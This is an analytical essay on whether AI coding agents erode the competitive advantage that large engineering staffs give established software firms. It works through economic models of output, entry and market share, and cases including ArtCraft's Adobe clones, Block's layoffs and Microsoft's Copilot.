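# Whether AI productivity gains erode the advantage that a large staff gives established firms

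## What a large engineering staff gives a firm, and when AI gains would cancel out

The amount of software a firm can build and maintain has long depended on how many engineers it can pay. An incumbent, or established firm, may employ thousands of them, while an entrant, or firm new to the market, may have twenty. The incumbent's headcount advantage is the part of its lead that comes from this difference. Investors use the word "moat" for anything that keeps rivals from competing away a firm's profits, and a large engineering staff can be one. Economists refer to barriers to entry, which keep new firms out of a market, and barriers to imitation, which stop rivals from copying what a firm does. AI that writes software could remove the headcount advantage, leave it unchanged, or enlarge it.

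The question arises now because coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code with little supervision) finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November. The best models now complete tasks that take an expert about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

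Agents do less well on everyday work than on benchmarks. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained and have a clear test of success, and METR likens them to work for a new hire or a freelancer, who does not know the firm's code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how agents did on OpenAI's research assignments without human help. In October they completed 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the task length agents can handle at an 80% success rate reach 33 times the length they manage inside OpenAI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra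 at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Firms still need people to direct and check the agents, so the number of engineers a firm has still matters.

### What many engineers buy

Outsiders often wonder what a large engineering staff does. In *I could do that in a weekend!*, Luu cannot think of one large software company that hasn't drawn comments from people sure they could build its product themselves. These people usually have in mind the program they see on the screen. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the writing of an IBM operating system, estimated that a finished product takes nine times as much effort as such a program, in a passage reproduced in Ballew's (2021) notes, *The Mythical Man-Month*. He attributed a threefold increase to making a private program fit for strangers to use, and another to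 designing, integrating and testing the components as one coherent system.

AI has made the visible part much easier to build. By October 2026 one developer had used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 to write open-source replacements for seven Adobe applications and, as TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* (2026) reports, for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The developer projected near-complete parity with Adobe within a month. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports less favorable figures from the project's own roadmap, which put the project at 45% ready for real work and 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agent work short of full parity. Even at the higher figure, forty agents working in parallel would finish in under five days if the work could be divided evenly among them.

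Engineers also have work to do after release. Some maintain the product by fixing faults, closing security holes and keeping it running as browsers and operating systems change. Some connect it to the other programs a customer uses, and these integrations need attention whenever one of those programs changes. Others build features for a single large customer, such as a report for its auditors or a login system that fits a hospital's rules. Little of this work shows in a demonstration, but a buyer with ten thousand employees may refuse a product without it.

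Goedecke, writing about large technology companies, quotes Luu's observation that engineers on almost any product can point to seemingly trivial features that add whole percentage points to revenue. At a firm with sales of $10 billion, one point is $100 million a year, which pays for many engineers. At a start-up with sales of $1 million, it is $10,000, so the start-up is right to skip the feature. A large staff also lets a firm run several projects at once and drop the disappointing ones. Goedecke notes that a company may rightly cancel a feature after six months of work, even though this looks slow from outside.

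### Why each added engineer brings less

Doubling the staff does not double any of this. Brooks gave the classic explanation in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A project's cost varies with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without needing to talk to one another, as in reaping wheat, but software engineers must talk. Each newcomer also has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and the training required grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Communication grows faster, because if everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people have n(n−1)/2 channels between them. Twenty engineers have 190 channels, while two thousand, a hundred times the staff, have 1,999,000, more than ten thousand times as many.

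Brooks's law follows from this: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification and illustrated it with an example. Three people have four months to do a job of twelve person-months, but the work planned for the first month takes them two. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two person-months of work get done that month. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people with one month to go, plus the extra work created by dividing the job again. The product is as late as it would have been if the manager had added nobody.

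The law concerns a single project, and a large firm runs many. It can split 2,000 engineers into 200 teams of ten. That leaves 9,000 channels inside the teams and, with one channel for each pair of teams, 19,900 between them. The total is less than 2% of the channels needed to connect every pair of engineers. This is largely how big software firms can exist, but dividing the work also creates problems. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, compare two people working side by side, who can hold a whole design in mind, with twenty people in subteams, who spend more time in meetings, lose meaning in handoffs and drift towards goals of their own. Unmitigated Risk's *Conway's Law Is Dying* gives the example of Google, which at one time had nearly a dozen messaging apps, with each team fighting for resources.

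How steeply the return falls is uncertain. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022) examined 201 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that output per person declined as teams grew. On six of its eight measures, a team of one had the highest output per member. But team size explained less than 15% of the variation between projects, so other factors matter much more. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) describes an earlier study of 58 open-source projects in which output per developer fell steeply, in inverse proportion to team size raised to the power 0.75. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a contrary result, in which output grew faster than team size, though the effect weakened above ten members. None of these figures applies directly to a company's staff, because open-source volunteers come and go and it is hard to say who belongs to a team.

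### The baseline: a gain for everyone cancels out

A short formula expresses the diminishing return:

Q = A × N^b

Q is the firm's output of finished software, in any consistent unit. N is the number of engineers, and A is productivity, measured as what one engineer working alone would produce. The exponent b determines how much output rises as the firm adds engineers, after accounting for the effort of coordinating them. Doubling the staff would double output if b were 1, but would raise it by about 62% if b were 0.7, an illustrative value.

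If an incumbent has 2,000 engineers, an entrant has 20, and A is 1 for both, the incumbent produces about 204 units and the entrant about 8. A hundredfold difference in staff therefore gives a 25-fold difference in output. We can then suppose that AI multiplies productivity by five, either for both firms or for the entrant alone.

| Case (b = 0.7) | Incumbent, 2,000 engineers | Entrant, 20 engineers | Ratio |
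|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | about 204 | about 8 | 25 |
| Both firms gain fivefold | about 1,020 | about 41 | 25 |
| Only the entrant gains fivefold | about 204 | about 41 | 5 |

A common gain, meaning one that raises every firm's productivity in the same proportion, cancels out when firms' outputs are compared. The ratio of the two outputs equals the ratio of the two values of A multiplied by (2,000/20)^b, and multiplying both values of A by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. This holds for any size of gain and any value of b, although b does affect the size of the headcount advantage. If b were 0.25, as the study of 58 projects would imply for total output, the incumbent would produce only about three times as much as the entrant, both before and after AI.

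The factor of five is a demanding assumption. Brooks's rule of thumb was to spend a third of a schedule on planning, a sixth on coding and half on testing. With those proportions, AI that made coding instantaneous would raise output by only 20%. AI that made both coding and testing five times faster would slightly more than double output. To reach a fivefold gain, it would also have to make planning five times faster.

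Firms may not all gain equally from AI, even though nearly all have access to the tools. Turkovic (2026), in *state of ai coding july 2026*, cites a survey in which 95% of engineers use AI tools every week and three quarters use them for at least half of their work. Unmitigated Risk reports from advisory work that a handful of people become dramatically more productive while most struggle, and attributes the difference to skill, not access or budget. That is one consultant's impression, but if it is right, firms with the same subscriptions could have quite different values of A.

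Anyone who claims that AI erodes the headcount advantage therefore has to explain why the gains would not cancel out. Unequal gains would be one reason, as the last row of the table shows, and a change in b would be another. At b = 0.5 the incumbent's output is 10 times the entrant's, and at b = 0.9 it is 63 times. AI that made coordination easier inside large organisations would raise b and so favour the incumbent.

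The ratio of the incumbent's output to the entrant's may also be the wrong measure, because a common gain can let the entrant into the market without changing that ratio. Suppose customers will not consider a product with less than 40 units of software behind it. Before AI, the entrant has 8 units and nothing to sell. After a fivefold common gain it has 41 and can enter the market, although the incumbent still produces 25 times as much. The gain has cut the fixed cost of entry, which is what a firm must spend before its first sale.

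### Staff, market share and profit

People discussing AI and large firms tend to conflate three outcomes. A large firm may employ fewer people, lose market share, or lose its excess profit, which is what it earns beyond its costs and the ordinary return its investors require. Each can happen without the others.

The management of Block, the payments company, presents it as an example of the first alone. *How AI Is Redrawing the Rules of Company Building* (Streisfeld, 2026) reports that Block decided to cut its staff by 40%, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, described this as a move towards AI tools and smaller teams and denied that financial distress was the cause. Executives have reasons to describe layoffs this way, and Streisfeld writes as an investor. Still, such a cut is compatible with a steady market share.

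The gains cancel out if both firms keep their engineers, but an incumbent that takes its whole gain as lower payroll gives up most of its lead in output. In the example above, an incumbent whose productivity has risen fivefold could dismiss about 1,800 of its 2,000 engineers and still produce its old 204 units. If the entrant has the same gain and keeps all 20 of its engineers, it now produces 41 units, and the ratio of the incumbent's output to the entrant's falls from 25 to 5. Whether the incumbent then loses customers depends on how much they cared about the additional software it could have produced.

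A firm can lose profit before it loses market share. Developer-First's *The real buyer of AI Coding* reports that talks about buying software companies now often start with the question "Why buy this company if we can rebuild it with AI?", and that some private equity firms try to recreate the target over a weekend before they approve a deal. This gives buyers a reason to offer less, even for a company that may not have lost any customers. Customers can also threaten to rebuild the software when they renew a contract. Streisfeld also points to the fall in the shares of Cloudflare and other established security firms in February 2026, after Anthropic launched a security tool. Share prices reflect expected profits, so the fall is evidence of investors' fears but not of lost customers.

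Opinion on how AI affects the headcount advantage divides roughly into three camps. One expects the advantage to erode, because cheap software lowers the fixed cost of entry and weakens the protection that incumbents used to get from high engineering costs and feature races. Another expects little change, because a tool that every firm can buy leaves the ranking of firms as it was, and the gains go largely to customers in lower prices. The third expects the largest firms to pull further ahead, because they can apply the same tools to more customers, data and computing power, and because, as Imas and colleagues argue, AI agents that coordinate better than people could lift the limit on how large a firm can usefully grow.

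## The case that AI erodes the advantage of size

AI could erode the advantage of size even if it raises productivity by the same proportion at small and large firms. Suppose that after such a gain, an incumbent with 2,000 engineers still produces 25 times as much software as an entrant with 20. The incumbent may lose ground anyway, because its customers may care little about the additional software, more firms may be able to afford to enter its market, and rivals may be able to reproduce in weeks code that took it years to write.

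### Extra software is worth less and less

People do not value a program by the amount of software in it. Someone who wants to crop holiday photographs, correct the colours and remove a stray passer-by has little use for the two-hundredth filter. A formula with this property is

value = Q / (Q + 50)

Q is still the firm's output of finished software. Value runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most that a product of this kind could be worth to a customer. The first 50 units of software provide a value of 0.5, the next 50 add 0.17, and the 50 after those add 0.08. The formula and the figure of 50 are illustrative, but any curve that flattens towards a ceiling eventually gives the same kind of result.

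| Case (b = 0.7) | Incumbent's output and value | Entrant's output and value | Ratio of values | Most the incumbent can charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | about 204, worth 0.80 | about 8, worth 0.14 | 5.7 | $66 |
| Both gain fivefold | about 1,020, worth 0.95 | about 41, worth 0.45 | 2.1 | $50 |
| Both gain 25-fold | about 5,110, worth 0.99 | about 204, worth 0.80 | 1.2 | $19 |

The gap in value almost closes, even though the incumbent's output is 25 times the entrant's in every row. Before AI, the incumbent already provided 80% of the possible value and could add little more, while the entrant still had most of it to gain. After a 25-fold gain, the entrant produces as much as the incumbent did before AI.

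The last column assumes a customer who values a perfect product at $100 a month and an entrant that gives its product away. The incumbent can charge no more than the difference in value between the two products, which falls from $66 to $19. At a price of $18, this customer would still choose the incumbent's product. The shrinking difference therefore reduces the incumbent's profit first, and its market share may not fall at all.

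Products differ in how soon further development stops adding much value. Platformer's *The case for making your own apps* reports a prediction by Kuyda, whose product Wabi is an app for making apps, that nobody will need to pay for meditation, nutrition or fitness apps because anyone can now build one. Kuyda has an interest in this being true, but such apps do need little software to be useful. Professional image editing needs far more. Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) tested ArtCraft, the suite of AI-written replacements for Adobe's programs, and found its Photoshop clone useful for basic and moderate editing but not yet able to replace Photoshop for most professionals. If this is typical, incumbents will lose their advantage first among their least demanding customers.

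Customers' wants may also grow with supply, which would undo the mechanism. Value in the formula depends only on how output compares with the figure of 50. If that figure rises to 250 while both firms' output rises fivefold, the ratio of values returns to 5.7. If it only doubles, to 100, the ratio is 3.1. Wants have grown before; for example, a word processor without a spelling checker once seemed complete. Large firms also have a motive to raise customers' expectations by spending more on quality. The argument for erosion holds only if output grows faster than wants, and the arithmetic can't establish that it will.

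### Cheaper entry divides the profit among more firms

AI can also lower the fixed cost of entry. A standard textbook model, named after the French economist Cournot, shows what follows. All firms in it are identical, and each decides how many copies to sell. Let m be the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of serving one more customer, and let each copy sold lower the market price by d. If one firm sells x copies and its rivals together sell y, it makes m − d(x + y) on each copy. Its gross profit, meaning profit before the cost of entry, is

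x × [m − d(x + y)]

The firm sells more until another copy would add nothing to this profit, which happens when m − dy − 2dx = 0. With n identical firms, the rivals' sales y are (n − 1)x, so each firm sells x = m / [d(n + 1)] copies and makes m / (n + 1) on each. Multiplying the two gives

gross profit per firm = S / (n + 1)², where S = m² / d

S expresses the size of the market in money. A firm with the market to itself would have a gross profit of S/4. New firms keep entering as long as the gross profit they can expect covers F, the fixed cost of entry. Entry stops when S / (n + 1)² = F, or

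n + 1 = √(S / F)

In a market with S = $100 million and an entry cost of $4 million, the square root is 5, so there is room for four firms, each with a gross profit of $4 million. If the entry cost falls to $0.25 million, the square root is 20, so there is room for 19 firms, each with a gross profit of $0.25 million. The profit on each copy falls to a quarter of what it was, and each firm's market share falls from 25% to about 5%.

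All the firms in this example have equally good tools. The four original firms lose because each paid the old entry cost of $4 million, expecting to earn it back, and now earns only $0.25 million. Gross profit across the market falls from $16 million to $4.75 million. Customers pay lower prices and buy more.

The example assumes that the cost of entry falls 16-fold, which is within the range suggested in *The 'AI Can't Code' Debate Is Over*. Its author, henryjrobinson, who is building a software product alone, estimates that problems which used to need $250,000 of development now need $5,000 to $25,000, a 10- to 50-fold drop. This is one developer's estimate, and it concerns products of modest scope.

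Cheaper development also opens markets that incumbents never served. In an essay drawing on Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, henryjrobinson argues that a company organised around customers who pay $50,000 each cannot make money from customers who pay $500. One example is software that helps hair and beauty salons keep their clients, at $79 to $149 a month. The United States has more than 80,000 salons, so even if all of them subscribed, sales would be only about $76 million to $143 million a year. A firm of five people could live well on a small part of a market that a very large software company can ignore.

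Arbesman (2026), in *Software Finds Its Natural Size*, argues that if a niche product is quick to build and soon covers its costs, its maker no longer has to promise investors an enormous market. Arbesman's examples include Ptable, a web periodic table that one person has run since 1997, and Bare Bones Software, which has worked on its text editor for over thirty years. Both long predate coding agents, so they show that a small software firm can last, but not that AI will produce more of them. Counts of new firms since 2022 are better evidence on that question.

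Customers can become entrants too, by building software for their own use. In a 2026 survey by Retool that henryjrobinson cites, 35% of enterprise teams had replaced at least one purchased tool with something they had built, and 78% expected to build more during the year. Retool sells software for building internal tools, so it benefits from such findings. The replacements tend to be workflow automation and administrative tools, which are peripheral to what established vendors sell.

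Easy entry does not make the entrants rich, because others can enter just as easily. In the example, each of the 15 newcomers earns a gross profit of $0.25 million, which equals its entry cost. The incumbents' excess profit goes to customers instead. An entrant that hopes to become the next dominant firm needs something other than cheap code to protect it from later entrants.

Besides paying for engineering, an entrant has to find customers, earn their trust and sometimes obtain regulatory approval, which adds to the fixed cost of entry. Economists use the term "complementary assets" for what a firm needs, besides the product itself, to profit from it. In the surveys henryjrobinson mentions, solo founders consistently name finding customers as their main constraint, and AI has increased the number of people competing for the same attention. Suppose engineering accounts for $3 million of the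 original $4 million and finding customers for the other $1 million. If only engineering becomes 16 times cheaper, the market has room for eight firms instead of 19, and even free engineering would make room for only nine. If engineering becomes 16 times cheaper but the crowd of new firms doubles the cost of finding customers, there is room for five, one more than before AI.

### Existing code gives less protection

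A mature program has long protected its owner because a rival had to write all of it again. Philip O'Toole describes this in *The source code was the moat. But not anymore*. He created rqlite, an open-source database that runs across several machines, and works on it outside a day job. Anyone may read and copy the code, but the work accumulated in it still protected rqlite, including its handling of unusual cases and failures. Someone who wanted a similar database with one more feature did best to add the feature to rqlite or start from a copy, because rebuilding the whole system for one feature made no sense.

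O'Toole then spent three days using coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, on rqlite. Features that had been put off for years because they were tedious to write and not worth the hours now took a fraction of the time. But O'Toole also concluded that somebody else could use the same agents to build a competing database sooner than O'Toole would have thought possible. O'Toole still thinks that distributed databases are hard to build and that experience running them matters, but that a finished code base is worth less than it was a year earlier.

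This is one developer's impression after three days, and O'Toole names no actual rival. O'Toole also acknowledges that rqlite is improving faster than it has for a long time, so the owner of an existing database gains too. But the owner gets the features that seemed least worth writing, while a newcomer gets the core that a database needs to be of any use. If customers value extra software less and less, the newcomer's gain matters more.

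Keeping source code secret also protects it less than before. Decompilation, which means working back from a finished program to source code that a programmer can read and change, used to be "brutally difficult", but AI now does it easily (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

ArtCraft tried copying on a larger scale, and without access to Adobe's code. Its main developer, Brandon Thomas, has 15 years' experience as a software engineer, according to Harper's *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* (2026). PHLEARN's *ArtCraft* (2026) reports that cloning Photoshop took two weeks. ArtCraft's website, *Capable open source tools*, now offers seventeen applications, many of them marked "early alpha" or "in development".

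*When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026) gives the project's published figures for PhotoCraft, its Photoshop clone, as roughly 76% for breadth of features and 46% for readiness for professional use. According to Popular AI, the first estimates mostly counted the Photoshop features that PhotoCraft had, and the developers began to rate readiness separately after users ran into trouble. A command can be present but behave differently from Adobe's, and a file can look right on the screen but have lost the structure needed to edit it.

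File handling shows how the two measures differ. According to ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft* page, the program opened 134 of 135 real Photoshop-format files and saved them again without changing a byte. Yet Popular AI found that PhotoCraft's biggest weakness for professionals was unreliable exchange of such files, especially those with complex Adobe-specific structures. Saving a file unchanged is an easier test than editing it and sending it back to a client who uses Photoshop.

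Readiness also seems to be improving slowly. The project's estimate was around 45% in mid-October, and Neely gave it as 46% in an essay of 25 November. If Neely's figure was current, readiness rose about a point in six weeks, although the developer had projected near-complete parity within a month. This fits Brooks's estimate that the visible program is a small part of the work.

The other clones vary in quality. Popular AI rated the replacement for Illustrator, Adobe's vector drawing program, among the strongest, but core professional tasks failed in the After Effects and InDesign replacements. In *Testing LightCraft*, Brennan (2026), an experienced Lightroom user, compared the photo-library clone with Adobe's Lightroom and found the editing features very similar and the export fast. ArtCraft keeps Adobe's menus, shortcuts and panels so that users need no retraining. This lowers the switching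 cost, which is the money, time or risk involved in changing supplier.

Business customers pay for much more than code. Support, security, legal compliance, integration and accountability still cost real money, as Neely concedes, and no serious head of IT would drop a creative suite because of a demonstration. If Photoshop corrupts a client's files, the customer can hold its supplier responsible, but a free clone may have no supplier to hold responsible. Brennan wonders how such projects will pay for themselves, and Harper reports that ArtCraft sells optional subscriptions that include AI usage. Legal doubts may also deter companies. PHLEARN asks whether the clones are lawful, and Brennan calls them a bit of a gray area. An entrant could sell support for a free clone, but it would then have to pay many of the people that cheap code had seemed to make unnecessary.

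Neely replies that this objection applies to the present quarter, and that even the threat of leaving already helps customers when they renew a contract. Evidence of actual use is weak. ArtCraft claims about 1.7 million downloads a day, which Neely treats with caution. If that count includes the updates its launcher installs for every application, it could be far above the number of users.

Adobe's share price does not show whether copying is the main threat. Fortune (2026) reported in April, half a year before ArtCraft's clones appeared, that the shares had fallen by more than 30% in twelve months. It linked the threat to design software to ChatGPT and Claude's growing ability to generate images and video. A customer who can ask a chatbot for a picture may need neither Photoshop nor a copy of it. That would erode Adobe's protection, but it would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not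 small firms.

### Large firms decide slowly

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that the company's size "has become a massive disadvantage" in AI. He was talking about the speed of decisions, not the cost of writing software. According to Windows Central's *Satya Nadella calls Microsoft's size a "massive disadvantage" in AI*, Nadella had spent a weekend studying how new companies build products. He told Mathias Döpfner of the publisher Axel Springer that they decide quickly because everyone involved in a product sits at the same table. Windows Central also suggests that such comments may prepare the ground for layoffs.

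Even if a large firm and a start-up use the same AI tools, the start-up can gain proportionally more if it makes decisions faster. Suppose a product takes six months to build at either firm, but the large firm needs another six months to agree on it and the start-up needs only one. The large firm takes 12 months in total and the start-up takes seven. If AI makes building five times faster at both, the large firm takes 7.2 months and the start-up 2.2. The large firm used to take 1.7 times as long as the start-up and now takes 3.3 times as long, because AI has shortened the building time they had in common but not the time they spend deciding.

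Microsoft's recent history partly supports this case. *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how GitHub Copilot, once the leading AI coding assistant, lost its place first to the start-up Cursor and then to Claude Code. In November 2025 an independent developer, Peter Steinberger, released OpenClaw, a free system that turns an AI model into an always-running agent. It needed access to passwords and payment details, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could not have launched it because people would have seen it as Microsoft launching a virus. Large suppliers are held accountable for their products, which makes customers trust them but also limits what they can release.

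But a firm can change how it makes decisions without shrinking to the size of a start-up. Nadella handed over many commercial duties to work on AI products and later merged Microsoft's two Copilot teams. Jacob Andreou, the executive in charge of Copilot's design, told Kahn that these teams had built two new agent products within weeks. Andreou is describing work he is responsible for, however, and a UBS analyst in the same article doubts that any large incumbent can change direction as fast as OpenAI or Anthropic.

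Tal Liani of Bank of America argues in Kahn's article that Microsoft's AI products don't need to be the best if they are good enough and customers get them cheaply as part of a bundle. Diminishing value then favours the incumbent, because when customers barely notice the difference between a good assistant and a slightly better one, they have little reason to leave for a start-up that releases the better one first.

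## The case that a tool open to everyone changes little

Microsoft and a ten-person start-up can rent the same AI models from the same few suppliers, much as both buy electricity. The argument that such a tool gives no firm a lasting edge predates language models. Carr (2003), in *IT Doesn't Matter*, made it about information technology in general. He argued that a firm gains an edge only by having or doing something its rivals cannot, so a resource has strategic value only while it is scarce. Computing was quickly becoming less scarce, with the price of a unit of processing power falling from $480 in 1978 to $4 in 1995. Once every firm must buy a resource and any firm can afford it, the resource becomes an ordinary business expense and no longer gives any of them an edge.

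Carr applied this only to technologies that are worth far more when many firms share them, such as railways, power grids and computer networks, and so end up open to all. A drug company, by contrast, can keep a patented compound to itself and profit from it for years. Even shared technologies can give one firm an edge early on, while high costs, legal rights, physical limits or a lack of common standards keep rivals out, or while the firm understands the technology better than they do. That opportunity passes as prices fall, standards spread and suppliers build the best ways of working into the product.

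Carr's main example was American Hospital Supply, a distributor that in 1976 introduced a system for ordering medical supplies by computer. For several years no other distributor had one, and from 1978 to 1983 the firm's profits grew by 18% a year. Then personal computers, packaged software and network standards made closed systems unattractive. By the early 1990s the firm's senior executives saw its system as "a millstone around their necks".

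### What Carr's critics answered

Harvard Business Review, which published the article, also printed replies to it. Vijay Gurbaxani, a professor of information systems, objected that managers who could make good use of technology were scarce, while technology never had been. He said companies spent five to ten times as much on the accompanying changes in management as on the technology. Paul Strassmann, a former chief information officer at Kraft and NASA, had found that firms with identical technology and similar budgets differed widely in profitability.

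John Seely Brown and John Hagel pointed to Wal-Mart, which kept its productivity about 40% above its competitors' by moving on to the next innovation while they copied its practices. Warren McFarlan and Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School doubted that the opportunity to gain an advantage from computers would end as it had for railways. Trains became about six times faster over 80 years, whereas computers became ten million times faster in 40.

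One of Carr's statistics was also weaker evidence than it seemed. He cited a finding by the consulting firm Alinean that the 25 companies with the highest economic returns spent 0.8% of revenue on information technology, compared with 3.7% at a typical company. Alinean's founder, Tom Pisello, replied that the worst performers spent just as little.

Carr answered that good management had always set firms apart, and that this did not make the technology the source of the difference. The more closely an advantage depends on a technology, the sooner rivals copy it. Carr concedes that two firms with the same tools may still get very different results, and denies only that the tools are the reason.

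Rented AI models fit Carr's description in most respects. Firms need little capital to start because they pay by use, and suppliers adopt much of what their customers discover. Reis, in *WTF is a Software Moat in 2026?*, warns founders who build a thin layer over a public model that the model's next update will include their special workflow. Reis also thinks large teams have lost their advantage in shipping features quickly, now that everyone can do it.

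AI departs from Carr's account in one way. Carr expected firms to stop writing their own software because ready-made programs cost a fraction as much. Coding agents make custom software cheap again, so a firm can fit its programs to the way it works. But its rivals can do the same, so any lasting difference comes from knowing what to build.

### Market share as a contest

Economists often model rivalry of this kind as a contest, in a form associated with Gordon Tullock. With n firms, the market share of firm i is

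share of firm i = eᵢ^r / (e₁^r + e₂^r + … + eₙ^r)

Effort, e, can represent a firm's output of finished software, which was Q in the earlier formula. The exponent r measures how strongly customers respond to differences in effort. At r = 0, every firm has the same share regardless of effort. At r = 1, shares are proportional to effort, and at r = 2, a firm that puts in twice the effort of its only rival has four times the rival's share.

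If AI multiplies every firm's effort by g, the top of the fraction and every term in the bottom gain the same factor, g^r:

(g × eᵢ)^r / [(g × e₁)^r + … + (g × eₙ)^r] = eᵢ^r / (e₁^r + … + eₙ^r)

The gain common to both firms cancels out for any values of g and r. The table applies the formula to the incumbent with 2,000 engineers and the entrant with 20, whose outputs differ 25-fold.

| Incumbent's market share | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
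|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 83% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Both gain fivefold | 83% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Only the entrant gains fivefold | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| Both gain fivefold and 19 similar entrants join | 20% | 56% | 97% |
| Incumbent gains tenfold, entrant fivefold | 88% | 98% | almost 100% |

People who expect size to lose its advantage can accept that the gain is equal but argue that the number of competitors will change. If cheap software brings in 19 more entrants, the incumbent's share falls from 96% to 56% at r = 1, although it still produces 25 times as much as any of them. They can also argue that r falls as output grows, because customers care less and less about additional software, and that shares therefore become more equal.

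People who expect the largest firms to pull ahead think the same tool is worth more to a firm with more complementary assets or more people to coordinate.

### Why customers get the gain

The contest also explains why firms might not profit from a common gain. Suppose two identical firms compete for a market worth V a year, with r = 1, and each unit of effort costs c. A firm that makes effort x against a rival's y earns

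V × x / (x + y) − c × x

One more unit of effort brings in V × y / (x + y)² and costs c, so the firm stops adding effort when the two are equal. Since the firms are identical, x = y, which gives V / (4x) = c, or

c × x = V / 4

Each of the two firms spends a quarter of the market's value on effort, whatever effort costs. In a market worth $100 million, each takes in $50 million, spends $25 million and keeps $25 million. If AI makes effort five times cheaper, each firm buys five times as much of it, and spending and profit stay the same. Customers get five times as much software for the same money. If one firm alone kept the saving, it would lose customers to the other.

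Customers may soon take the productivity gains from AI for granted. In a comment on the essay *Don't call it a moat*, an employee of an AI consulting company describes a client who asked for a clone of the video-calling service Zoom as if it were a few days' work.

The gain can also reach customers through lower prices. Suppose serving a customer costs the incumbent $30 a year and its nearest rival $50, and the two products are equally good. The incumbent can charge just under $50 without losing the customer. If AI cuts both costs by 80%, to $6 and $10, the most it can charge falls to just under $10. It still serves the whole market, but its profit per customer drops from about $20 to about $4, so its total profit falls unless the lower price brings in many more customers.

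There is little sign yet of such a collapse in software prices. Haber and Rampell, of the venture capital firm a16z, use Salesforce as a test. Its gross margin is 80%, so the direct cost of serving customers is only a fifth of its revenue. They reason that if anyone could easily replace its product, the margin should fall to 1% or customers should leave, but they had not seen companies stop buying software.

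AI suppliers may also keep part of the gain. Carr noted that the firms that supply standardised infrastructure often become lucrative monopolies or oligopolies. If a few AI companies can raise their prices together, software firms will pay more and customers will get less of the benefit, though the ranking of the software firms need not change.

### Block cut its staff and kept its market

An incumbent can also respond to AI by shrinking. Block runs Cash App, a consumer payment app, and Square, which handles payments for shops and restaurants. In February 2026 it announced in its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Dorsey, its chief executive, wrote that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools "can do more and do it better", and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

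In the contest, such a cut seems safer when r is low or when the rival makes the same cut. If one of two equal firms dismisses 40% of its engineers while the other keeps all of its own, the first firm's output falls to 70% of its rival's when b = 0.7. Its market share drops from 50% to 41% if r = 1, but only to 48% if r = 0.25. If both firms make the cut, each keeps 50%.

Critics thought over-hiring and a falling share price explained Block's layoffs more simply than AI did. Block had grown from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022 (Small, 2026, *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’*), and its share price had fallen 40% since early 2025. Even after the cut, it had over 50% more employees than in 2019. The Decoder notes that Block had capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023, and Gizmodo counts three earlier rounds of layoffs since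 2024. Malik (2026) quotes Dorsey admitting that Block over-hired during the pandemic because he had built separate company structures for Square and Cash App.

Dorsey replied that Block had dealt with the over-hiring two years earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that he was aiming for more than $2 million of gross profit per person, compared with $500,000 from 2019 to 2024. Block's figures partly support him, since its 2025 gross profit of $10.36 billion was already about $1 million per person. But the new target is little evidence of AI's effect, because dividing the same profit among 6,000 people gives $1.7 million each, regardless of why the others left.

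Block's business kept growing after the cut. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, report that in the third quarter gross profit rose 27% at Cash App and 14% at Square from a year earlier. Cash App had 60 million monthly users in September, up from 59 million in December. Gross profit for the whole company grew 22%, close to the 24% growth in the last quarter before the cut. These figures show no sign of customers leaving, though they do not measure market share directly.

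They are weaker evidence that AI did the work of the people who left. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out some costs such as restructuring, nearly doubled to $923 million, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Losses on loans and other payments owed to Block also rose, by 66% to $602 million. Gross profit minus adjusted operating income and these losses leaves about $1.7 billion in other operating costs, only about 6% less than a year before. Product development spending fell 11%, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Both declines are small beside a 40% cut in staff, so Block has probably spent much of its wage savings on other things. Eight or nine months is also a short time for the effects of neglected maintenance to appear.

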